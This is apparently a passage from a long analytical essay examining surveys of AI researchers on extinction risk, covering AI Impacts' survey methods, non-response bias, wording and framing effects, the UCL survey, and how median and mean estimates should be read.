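The worst case for 2023 also leaves out the 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. If none of them were worried, the share of worried people among everyone who opened the survey would fall from 58 to 49 percent. AI Impacts notes that these people could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and that only the third mentioned human extinction, so many probably left without reaching it. Still, they are the only group known to have looked at the survey before turning it down.

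The vague invitation was meant to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. It can only have worked on people who did not recognise the survey, and the 2016 and 2022 rounds had received plenty of publicity. Grace has some evidence that recognition mattered little. In 2016, when hardly anyone knew AI Impacts, the response rate was somewhat higher and the median for "extremely bad" was the same 5 percent. In 2022 she also sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. Each combination drew a response rate of 8 or 9 percent before the reminders.

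The comparison over time is useful. The logo test is weaker than it looks because it counted how many people responded, not what they believed. Grace herself says it was not a careful experiment. If a logo attracted a hundred worried researchers and put off a hundred unworried ones, the response rate would not change.

### Interest in the subject

If researchers who care about the long-run future of AI were more likely to take part, they could have raised the survey's risk estimates. When asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3 percent of respondents chose the highest answer, "a great deal", which came with the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". AI Impacts uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who work on AI safety.

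The figure holds up well as a limit on specialists. If all of these people were worried and were removed from the sample, about 53 percent of the remaining respondents would still be worried. The figure is too low as a limit on people with an opinion, who can enjoy being asked about a subject without having a professional interest in it. The next answer down was "a lot", with the example "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". Together the two answers account for 1,113 people, or about 40 percent of respondents.

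Grace's best reply avoids this problem. She looked only at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5 percent. People don't spend fifteen minutes on a survey out of concern about something they have barely considered, so committed worriers cannot have produced the headline number.

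Some doubt remains because the people in this subgroup also chose to respond. A researcher who finds all talk of smarter-than-human machines silly would belong to it but might be especially likely to ignore the email. The result rules out bias from strong interest in the subject, but not a milder bias towards people who don't mind speculating. The $50 helps reduce that bias by giving people a reason to answer that is unrelated to the subject.

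The stronger that reply is, the more serious the other doubt becomes. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, expert reflection contributes little to the 5 percent figure. Christiano thought the sample was good enough, but he called this a much larger complication than non-response. Writing under Grace's post, he interpreted the results as showing that typical machine-learning researchers have not thought seriously about the impacts of AI, and that their intuitive reaction is that a range of bad outcomes is plausible. On that reading, the results are useful information about the profession, but they are not a risk assessment by people who have studied the risk.

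Those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a higher median, 9 percent. Either thinking about the danger makes people more worried, or worried people think about it more, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. An appendix to their paper contains a more dramatic figure that should not be used, because it contradicts the next table. According to that figure, 71 percent of those who had thought more gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance above 10 percent. The table puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5 percent, which means at least half of them answered 5 percent or lower.

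### Refusing on principle

Thomas Dietterich turned down the 2023 survey because he objected to its questions. Refusals of this kind damage a survey most, because the opinions being measured affect who answers. Another critic, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Scientific American that he had taken part and later regretted it.

In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they were declining, and twelve used it. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down or attention moving from other problems to long-term risks. AI Impacts thinks this suggests that refusals on principle, like Dietterich's, could make up about 10 percent of non-respondents, but it doubts that the true figure is so high and says the effect would be small in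 any case.

The arithmetic mostly supports Grace. Suppose that 10 percent of the people who did not respond in 2023 refused on principle, that none of these refusers were worried, and that the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. The share of worried researchers would drop from 58 to 53 percent. If the proportion of refusers were two in twelve, as in the small poll, the share would drop to about 50 percent. The poll had only twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands, too few to show which proportion is closer to the truth.

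The corrections can also be combined. Suppose the 10 percent who refused on principle are kept, and the remaining non-respondents resemble only those respondents who had no particular interest in the subject. Under these pessimistic but not absurd assumptions, 49 percent of researchers are worried and the median falls just short of 5 percent.

### Senior researchers and other missing groups

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She told Scientific American that she generally does not answer emails from strangers asking for extra work. She added that a survey like this will attract people who have less email to answer or who want to make themselves heard, and so more junior people.

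Mitchell was right about who responds. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. The share of people working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among non-respondents. The share of women was 66 percent as large, though women made up only about one in ten of either group. People in Asia were 84 percent as likely as average to respond.

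These gaps matter only if the groups hold different opinions, and for the most part they don't:

| Respondents | Share giving "extremely bad" at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 10 years in their current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in their current field | 48.0% |

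Respondents' citation counts made almost no difference to their answers. People with twenty years in their field were about ten percentage points less likely to be worried than respondents as a whole, but nearly half of them were still worried. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5 percent for the probability of extinction. If anything, the shortage of respondents from Asia lowered the result, because people who had taken their first degree there gave a median of 10 percent. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but there were too few women in the field for their absence to change the result much.

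This is good evidence against Mitchell's worry, but it only compares senior respondents with junior respondents. It cannot show what senior people who ignored the invitation think, and adjusting for age or citations would not reveal that. Mitchell's own reason for not answering is reassuring, because a dislike of unsolicited work has no obvious connection with views on extinction.

Mitchell's other objection is that AI Impacts does not recruit from the conferences FAccT and AIES, which Mitchell calls the top venues for work on ethics and AI. Even a perfect response rate would not fix this, because the survey covered only authors at the six chosen venues. AI Impacts' expansion from two venues to six in 2023 does little to answer the objection, though it is sometimes offered as an answer, because all four new venues publish mainly technical work. Respondents from the new venues held much the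 same opinions as those from the old ones, but their agreement is little evidence of what people who study the effects of AI on society think.

Omitting people who study how governments and companies use AI is defensible if the survey is cited as a survey of technical researchers, but it becomes a problem when the survey is cited for what "the experts" believe about catastrophe. Those people have a claim to expertise that someone doesn't gain by publishing a paper on image recognition. Adding a few hundred of them to a list of 20,000 would hardly change the overall result, so a separate survey would be more informative.

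### Who pays for the survey

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with ties to effective altruism, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded work on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Critics quoted in Scientific American see a conflict of interest, because effective altruists have increasingly treated AI as a threat to human existence, and earlier backers of AI Impacts had also paid for campaigns about that threat. Grace replied that she could "probably denounce EA or something", and that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

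In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, she later replied that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. She added that much of the money went to the respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

This refutes the charge that funders pay for a result, but it supports a subtler one, that funding influences which questions researchers are asked and which numbers reach the newspapers. If money is easy to find for surveys that ask about extinction, there will be more of them than if funders cared mainly about privacy or jobs, even if everyone involved is honest. This influence doesn't make the answers false. AI Impacts has adopted several of the usual safeguards against anything worse. It registered its analysis plan in advance, published the questions and the anonymised data,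 and put the paper through peer review.

### The London survey

In the summer of 2024 a group at University College London ran a larger survey, which critics of AI Impacts often prefer. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group started with 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language, posted to the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. These papers had 165,226 different authors, and the group invited a random sample of 99,516 of them. It kept the survey open for a month, sent two reminders, and offered no payment.

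This list is broader than the one AI Impacts used. It includes scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, so it partly addresses Mitchell's complaint about missing perspectives. But it also relies on a looser definition of an AI researcher. Preprints do not have to pass review at a leading conference, and about 5 percent of the London respondents said their job involved AI only slightly or not at all.

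The London survey has two published response rates, 7.6 percent and 4 percent, and both are correct because they count different people. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. Of those who started, 5,318 finished. The researchers kept only the completed surveys whose respondents had ticked "yes" on the consent form, which left 4,260, or 4.3 percent of those invited. AI Impacts rounds this to 4 percent when it compares the London survey with its own, which had a response rate of 15 percent.

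That comparison is a little generous to AI Impacts, which divides by working addresses only and counts everyone who answered at least one question. Measured against all the addresses each group used, the two surveys look like this:

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | London, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started the survey | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
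| Analysed | 2,778 (13.8%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

AI Impacts did at least twice as well on any of these counts, and payment is the most likely reason. Its drop-out rate was also much lower. Nearly a third of the people who started the London survey did not finish it, so the London group cannot use the argument that defends the 2023 result against concerns about drop-outs.

AI Impacts also complains that the London population was not transparent and that the paper reports no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. The first complaint seems unfair, because the 2026 paper gives the categories, dates and numbers. The second is partly right. Reminders are an effort to reduce the bias, but the paper has no comparison of respondents with non-respondents like the one AI Impacts made.

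Readers may suspect the organisers' motives here as well. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the 2023 survey as the work of "an organisation with a focus on existential risk", but their own paper opens by criticising the field of AI safety for putting speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate ones. If an organiser's opinions are a reason to distrust a survey, both surveys are suspect. The London survey found that few researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and its organisers had expected a result like that.

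The London survey has about 50 percent more respondents than the AI Impacts survey, but its result could be further from the truth. Only 4.3 percent of those invited are in its final data, so the true share of invitees who hold a given view could lie anywhere in a range of almost 96 percentage points, compared with 85 for AI Impacts. A small survey that nearly everyone answered would give a much narrower range. Suppose a team picked 200 authors at random, 160 responded, and 58 percent of those were worried. The true share among the 200 would be between 46 and 66 percent, whatever the other 40 believed. Chance error would add about 7 points either way, because 200 is a small sample of the field.

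In a comment on Grace's post, Lilly proposed a similar approach, inviting 4,000 people and offering each of them $100. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before, and "if anything it lowered the response rate". She still lists paying some respondents much more as one way AI Impacts could measure the bias. Personal appeals may not work either. Müller and Bostrom urged 28 of their own non-respondents by email to reply, and got three answers.

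## How the wording of a question changes the answer

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in four ways, and some of the differences between the answers are hard to explain by respondents' beliefs about AI. Even if all 20,000 researchers had replied, it would still be unclear what their answers measured.

One question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) went to everybody. It began "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist". Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes to show how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". The worst outcome was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

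The other three questions share most of their words. Each opens with "What probability do you put on", names a cause, and goes on: "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One of them then adds a time limit. Each respondent saw one of the three, chosen at random. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
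|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact "extremely bad", assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Cause: "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Cause: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Cause: "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI Impacts calls the finding of at least 5 percent "robust across question variants". The medians support this, but the figures in the other columns are less consistent.

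### A part larger than the whole

A catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI is also a catastrophe caused by AI advances. The reverse doesn't hold, since people could use perfectly obedient AI to fight a war that ends civilisation. A consistent respondent should therefore give loss of control a probability no higher than the one they give to AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was 10 percent for loss of control and 5 percent for the broader event that contains it, and the chart in Grace and colleagues' paper has the same two values.

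Nobody saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have produced two groups with similar beliefs. If everyone were consistent, the narrower question could have the higher median only by chance. That is a poor explanation here, because the means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys of this size. The narrower question also had the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5 percent against 15.7 percent.

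The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it is. The median reaches 10 percent once half the group answers 10 or more. In the loss-of-control group 51 percent did so, compared with 47 percent in the general group. Because so many people answered exactly 5 percent, this difference of about four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

One possible reason that more detail raises the answer is that naming a cause helps people picture the event, and an event that comes easily to mind seems more likely. Another is that some respondents may have misread the question, taking "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as given and estimating only whether it would cause extinction. That conditional probability can correctly be higher than the probability that humans lose control and go extinct as a result. AI Impacts could separate the two explanations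 by asking some respondents how likely humans are to lose control.

Either way, the inconsistency weakens the claim to know what probability researchers assign to the risk. AI Impacts infers "5 percent or more" from its three questions by treating the probability of a narrower risk as a minimum for a broader one. By the same reasoning, the 10 percent given for loss of control should be the minimum for AI in general, yet the researchers who got the general question answered 5 percent. Most respondents may have no settled figure in mind, only a sense that the risk is real and smallish, which they express as different numbers depending on the wording.

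The gap between the question that assumes HLMI and the other three is larger, but people seldom mention it because it is hard to see in the medians. The mean answer was 9 percent when AI Impacts asked respondents to assume HLMI, and between 14.4 and 19.4 percent when it didn't. A person's overall probability of catastrophe averages over futures with and without HLMI, so it can exceed their probability for a future with HLMI only if they think AI would be more dangerous without HLMI, which is a strange view.

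The five-box format may explain part of the difference. Respondents who have to divide 100 percent among five outcomes may hesitate to put 40 into one of them, but not hesitate to give the same figure in answer to a single question. Or some respondents may think permanent disempowerment would be bad but not "extremely bad". Part of the higher figure would then describe a future they consider less terrible than extinction, and it would be misleading to cite it as if they considered the two equally terrible. Everyone answered the five-box question and nearly everyone answered one of the others, so the anonymised data could be used to compare individual respondents' answers.

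The two kinds of question even disagree about the trend. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of people giving it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38. The mean for the general extinction question went from 15.7 to 16.2. A journalist with the first set of figures could have written that AI researchers were calming down. With the second, there was no story. (Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so a modest change could have escaped notice.)

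### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Grace and colleagues have studied wording most closely in their questions about dates. They asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve, so they should agree. In 2023, the 50 percent point was 17 years away for respondents who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities.

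The second format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get their published date of 2047. This is reasonable when both formats are unreliable, but it puts 2047 between two quite different answers, and few people may actually believe in that date.

Asking about jobs instead of tasks made a much bigger difference. HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at every task. "Full automation of labor", which appears in another part of the survey, requires them to do so in every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all or nearly all jobs. Yet the combined forecast put a 50 percent chance of machines reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the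 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues say they cannot explain this, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. And the people asked about occupations first had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just looked for the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating everything than someone who reads "every task" in the abstract and may not think of the hard cases. If that is what happened, the later date reflects more thought, though it could also reflect too much attention to one example.

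In a third method, respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they entered it, and Grace and colleagues extrapolated that rate of progress. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with estimates of 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. This gives some support to the 24-year estimate, but it depends on the remaining progress being no harder than the progress so far.

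The survey can still be used to track change. The combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 with the wording held constant, so wording cannot have caused the move. Even the later forecast from the two question formats in 2023, 34 years, was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Some wording changes also have no detectable effect. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave half of the respondents a definition with one extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, and the two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable.

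Questions about extinction risk are harder for AI researchers than questions about dates, because they have watched machines fail at tasks and then succeed at them but have no such experience of extinction. Even on dates, a change of format doubled their answer, which casts doubt on their answers about risk. Grace and colleagues themselves conclude that if unimportant changes in a question produce large changes in the responses, even the combined answer to any one version may be a poor guide to the truth.

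### One in thirty million

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in wording or format that should not matter. The largest one appeared among people who are not AI researchers. Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament on extinction risks, also surveyed 912 college graduates. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent, or 1 in 50.

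In a follow-up with the same pool of graduates, Karger and colleagues first showed them ten examples of events with known odds, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million.

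The experiment shows that most of these people had no stable belief about the size of the risk. It doesn't show that the second answer was their real one or that percentages had inflated the first. Percentages may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, but a list that includes lightning and newborn presidents may draw them just as strongly towards odds of one in millions. By the second method, the typical graduate thought AI was a third as likely to end humanity this century as a random baby is to become president, an estimate that few of them can have reached by thinking about AI.

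The question format may also have affected AI researchers' answers, though Grace gives several reasons to doubt that their 5 percent stands for something tiny. She points out that a person who believes the risk is 0.0001 percent, and who feels obliged to write a whole number, would write 0 or 1, not 5. But the graduates apparently did write 5 for a risk they considered tiny, since their median for extinction from all causes was 5 percent in one format and less than a hundred-thousandth of a percent in the other. Rounding can't explain that gap, so the format could have affected the researchers' answers even if they weren't rounding.

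Her argument from the rest of the distribution is much better. Nearly half of the respondents to the general question answered 10 percent or more. If people who answered 5 percent really meant less than 1 percent, then either everyone who gave those higher answers also meant a tiny number, or many researchers put the risk above 10 percent and hardly any put it around 5. Either would be odd. Someone who answers 50 percent would presumably write "1 in 2" in the other format. So changing the format might well lower the median but still leave a large minority of researchers who see a substantial risk.

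Grace also expects that, if the effect were real and lasting, people would lower their estimates as they thought more about the subject and came across other rare events to compare it with. Instead, the respondents who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher numbers. But they too were answering in percentages, and people who discuss AI risk at length mostly do so in percentages, so their higher numbers are only weak evidence against the effect. Grace does make a fair point that only one experiment has found the effect and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

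In a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the post that introduced the tournament report, an institute employee speaking in a personal capacity said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's own participants less, because the experts mostly had considered views already and superforecasters are fluent with probabilities. The first reason does not carry over well to the AI Impacts survey, where most respondents had not thought enough about the matter to have their own views. Numeracy is a better reason to expect a smaller effect there, and Grace and colleagues also suggest that expertise and quantitative training would make researchers less susceptible.

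A commenter replied that "less" could cover a wide range of effects. If the effect on AI researchers were a hundredth as large, a factor of 6,000 instead of 600,000, their median would fall from 1 in 20 to 1 in 120,000. A factor of two would lower it only to 1 in 40, which would hardly matter.

AI Impacts could test the effect of wording in a single round of its survey. Karger and colleagues changed both the examples and the format, so the test would first need to separate their effects. Another commenter under the announcement proposed doing this by pairing percentages with rare examples, and "1 in X" with common ones, such as the roll of a die or a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 of dying in a car accident. AI Impacts could randomly assign respondents to these two versions, the present one, or "1 in X" with no examples. With 2,700 respondents, even a tenfold difference would be easy to detect.

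AI Impacts could also show respondents their answer in the other format ("5 percent is 1 in 20") and let them revise it. If most researchers stood by 1 in 20 after looking at a list of rare events, the objection would be very weak. To learn which format is more accurate, AI Impacts could ask both groups about rare events whose frequency is known and compare their errors. Until someone runs such a test on AI researchers, the 5 percent figure will remain open to this objection, even if more people respond to the survey.

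### Objections to what the questions say

Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American that he objected to the survey partly because some questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will be built. Not every AI researcher accepts this assumption. He said almost any result from such questions could be used to support alarming conclusions.

The problem he describes is real for some respondents. Take a sceptic who gives HLMI a 10 percent chance of ever existing, but thinks that if it did exist there would be a 20 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Without HLMI, the sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent. The overall estimate is

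0.20 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.029,

or about 3 percent. The survey records 20 percent, and the sceptic joins the 38 percent of respondents who gave "at least a 10 percent chance" to disaster.

The correction is small for a more typical respondent. Someone who answers 5 percent assuming HLMI, and sees no danger otherwise, would have an overall estimate below 1 percent only if they gave HLMI less than a 20 percent chance of ever existing. Such a low chance is hard to reconcile with the combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2047. Even using the much later forecast for all occupations as a stand-in for HLMI would only halve the 5 percent over the next hundred years or so.

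Dietterich's objection does not apply to three of the four questions, which make no such assumption and whose answers are no lower. The results could also have been reassuring, since respondents were free to put no probability on "extremely bad" and all of it on "extremely good", and a median of zero for "extremely bad" would have been reported very differently. The objection is best directed at people who quote the conditional figure without the condition.

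He also thinks the survey is written from a doomer's perspective, which could raise respondents' risk estimates by keeping them thinking about disaster. AI Impacts has said that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first offered extinction as an example. Anyone with the public data can check whether those people answered the long-run question differently from the other half, as they should have if the order of topics matters much.

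An added assumption can also be very short. The organisers of the Harvard event used AI Impacts' general question but added a parenthetical about AI being "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space. Their audience gave far higher answers than the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists both changes among the reasons for the gap, though how much they contributed is unknown.

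Tim van Erven, who took part in the survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that it encourages "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" this would happen. He added that respondents could not tell what the imagined AI could do, or when. These omissions make the answers hard to interpret. One respondent may have pictured a machine that seizes power, another an engineered plague, and a third no specific mechanism, so the median of their answers does not estimate the risk from any one of them.

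Still, a question about the total risk has to leave the mechanism open, because a question about one mechanism leaves out the others. The loss-of-control question comes closest to what van Erven wants, and it received the highest answers of the four, so more detail would not necessarily have led to lower answers. A survey could instead take respondents through a scenario step by step, but this would bias the result downward. If people gave each of five necessary steps a 60 percent chance, the scenario would come out at 8 percent, and each further step would lower that figure, even if it only spelled out what the others implied.

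AI Impacts did ask about some parts of a mechanism elsewhere in the survey. Respondents judged how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82 percent thought it likely or very likely that at least some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median below an even chance. Grace and colleagues note that a leading argument for extinction-level danger depends on this trait. Readers can learn more about why researchers might or might not be worried from these answers than from a more precise version of the 5 percent figure.

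Grace herself concedes the objection to the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts included it to cover outcomes that would effectively end humanity even if some people survived. As a result, a respondent who gives extinction a 1 percent chance and disempowerment 9 percent has to answer 10 percent, and newspapers then report that answer as the chance that AI will kill everyone. Scientific American's summary of the headlines in January 2024 was that researchers saw a 5 percent chance AI "could wipe out humanity".

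Grace thinks literal extinction may account for a small share of the combined estimate. Some respondents wrote in risks other than extinction when they had the chance, and in her experience AI researchers more often express concern about other things. She adds that extinction and disempowerment may bring different causes to mind. This seems important because a gradual transfer of decisions to machines could disempower people permanently without violence, and a researcher might find that far more likely than a massacre. Survey designers could easily ask about extinction and disempowerment separately. The merged question is still the right one for anyone who cares about existential catastrophe, which includes both, as long as they describe it correctly.

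### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4 percent (about 126) named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative dangers.

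An open question has an advantage here because it does not suggest extinction to respondents. The result is good evidence that most AI researchers, without prompting, worry more about something else. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

The London survey's result is not evidence against a median of 5 percent, because that survey recorded people's greatest worry and not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A researcher can think that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and is certain to flood the next election with fake videos. That researcher may well name the videos when asked for one worry, because they are sooner and more likely. If all 3,718 people had answered this way, the survey would have recorded nobody who worried most about existential risk.

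AI Impacts' own respondents gave a similar ranking when they rated eleven scenarios, so the results of the two surveys agree more than their organisers do. A powerful AI causing a catastrophe because its goals are wrong came seventh by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned, well behind false information. The same researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome.

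The 3.4 percent figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team reduced these to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories. With so many categories, the average one got less than 3 percent, so existential risk, at 3.4 percent, was slightly above average.

Several neighbouring worries have categories of their own:

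| Category | Share of answers | Description by O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Ensuring AI aligns with human values or control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Advanced AI causing catastrophic or irreversible harm |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

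Together these come to 12 percent if no answer fell into two of the categories, and to as little as 4 percent if the categories overlapped as much as possible. Not all of these answers belong in a count of existential worries. Someone who fears that a hospital will rely on a badly aligned program is worried about alignment, but not about the fate of humanity. But O'Donovan and colleagues' example of disempowerment is a worry about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and general. Under AI Impacts' question, that would have counted as a catastrophe if it was severe and permanent, but the London headline leaves it out.

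A fair summary is that somewhere between 4 and 12 percent named a worry of this kind. That is still a small minority, so the main London finding holds. But it does not support the further claim that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and not as a potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed, though O'Donovan and colleagues did not define the term. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 percent against 1 percent), but nearly all of them named something else.

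### What "plausible" means

Julian Michael and colleagues used another kind of question in their 2022 survey of computational linguists, who work on language and AI. They asked respondents whether they agreed that it is "plausible" for the decisions of AI systems to cause a disaster this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, about one in twenty of those eligible, 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed.

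Writers can use this result to argue either side, since a third of a field is a large minority to hold such a view, but two thirds is a clear majority against it. How well it matches the AI Impacts results depends on what "plausible" means. If it means a chance of at least 10 percent, the results are close, because 41 percent of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least that probability to extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years. If it means at least 5 percent, the linguists seem less worried, because more than half of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least that probability.

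The events also differ. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave humanity in control of its future, so the linguists were asked about a lower threshold of harm than extinction, which should have led more of them to agree. But the statement covers only decisions made by AI, which seems to exclude a dictator or terrorist who uses AI as a tool, and that should have led fewer to agree. A linguist who put the chance at 3 percent could have either agreed or disagreed with the statement.

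## What an average of divided opinions tells us

The median answer to the general extinction question in 2023 was 5 percent. The 1,321 answers could have that median even if most of them were far from 5 percent.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the anonymised data and found that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so neither 4 nor 40 percent would be an unusual answer. At least one person answered 0 and at least one answered 100. The mean was 16.2 percent, and the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points. At most 3 percent of respondents gave an answer between 5 and 10 percent, since 47 percent answered 10 or more and at least half answered 5 or less.

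Many individual respondents were also uncertain. Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent gave some probability to both an "extremely good" and an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence. Even among those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. So the field is not split between people who are sure of disaster and people who are sure of safety.

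### Two ways to misreport a median

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns readers not to confuse a median probability of 5 percent with "about 5% of people expect extremely bad outcomes". A reader who mistakes the probability for a share of researchers would conclude that 95 percent of the field sees nothing to fear. In the 2022 survey, however, nearly half of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Even if "expect" means giving an outcome at least an even chance, the 5 percent figure is wrong, because 9 percent of respondents did so.

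IFLScience made a different error in its report on the 2023 survey, writing that "the mean prediction put the odds at 5 percent". That figure was the median, and the mean was about three times as high. A reader who takes 5 percent for the mean will assume that it already reflects how high the highest answers were.

The median doesn't depend on how far above it the high answers are, so it can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least an even chance rose from 3 to 9 percent, according to AI Impacts. The median probability was 5 percent in both years.

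### Pooling five answers

Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent, and the mean is 86.1 divided by 5, or 17.2 percent. Forecasting researchers often prefer another rule, the geometric mean of odds. To apply it, one converts each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability:

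(0.0010 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0457

0.0457 / 1.0457 ≈ 4.4%.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each rule responds to:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 1, 5, 20, 60% | 5% | 17.2% | 4.4% |
| Highest answer 95% instead of 60% | 5% | 24.2% | 7.1% |
| Middle answer 2% instead of 5% | 2% | 16.6% | 3.6% |
| Lowest answer one in a million instead of 0.1% | 5% | 17.2% | 1.1% |
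| Lowest answer 0 instead of 0.1% | 5% | 17.2% | 0% |

The median is the best of the three for describing a profession's opinion. A few joke answers, extreme views or misplaced decimal points hardly change it, and respondents gain no influence by exaggerating. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers lie from the middle, which matters a great deal when estimating a danger.

The mean is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the experts is right but has no idea which. Suppose one mushroom expert gives a 40 percent chance that a mushroom is deadly, and another gives one in a million. The mean is 20 percent, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 1,200. Most people would leave the mushroom alone because there is a fair chance that the worried expert is right, and if so the danger is serious. The same reasoning supports using the mean.

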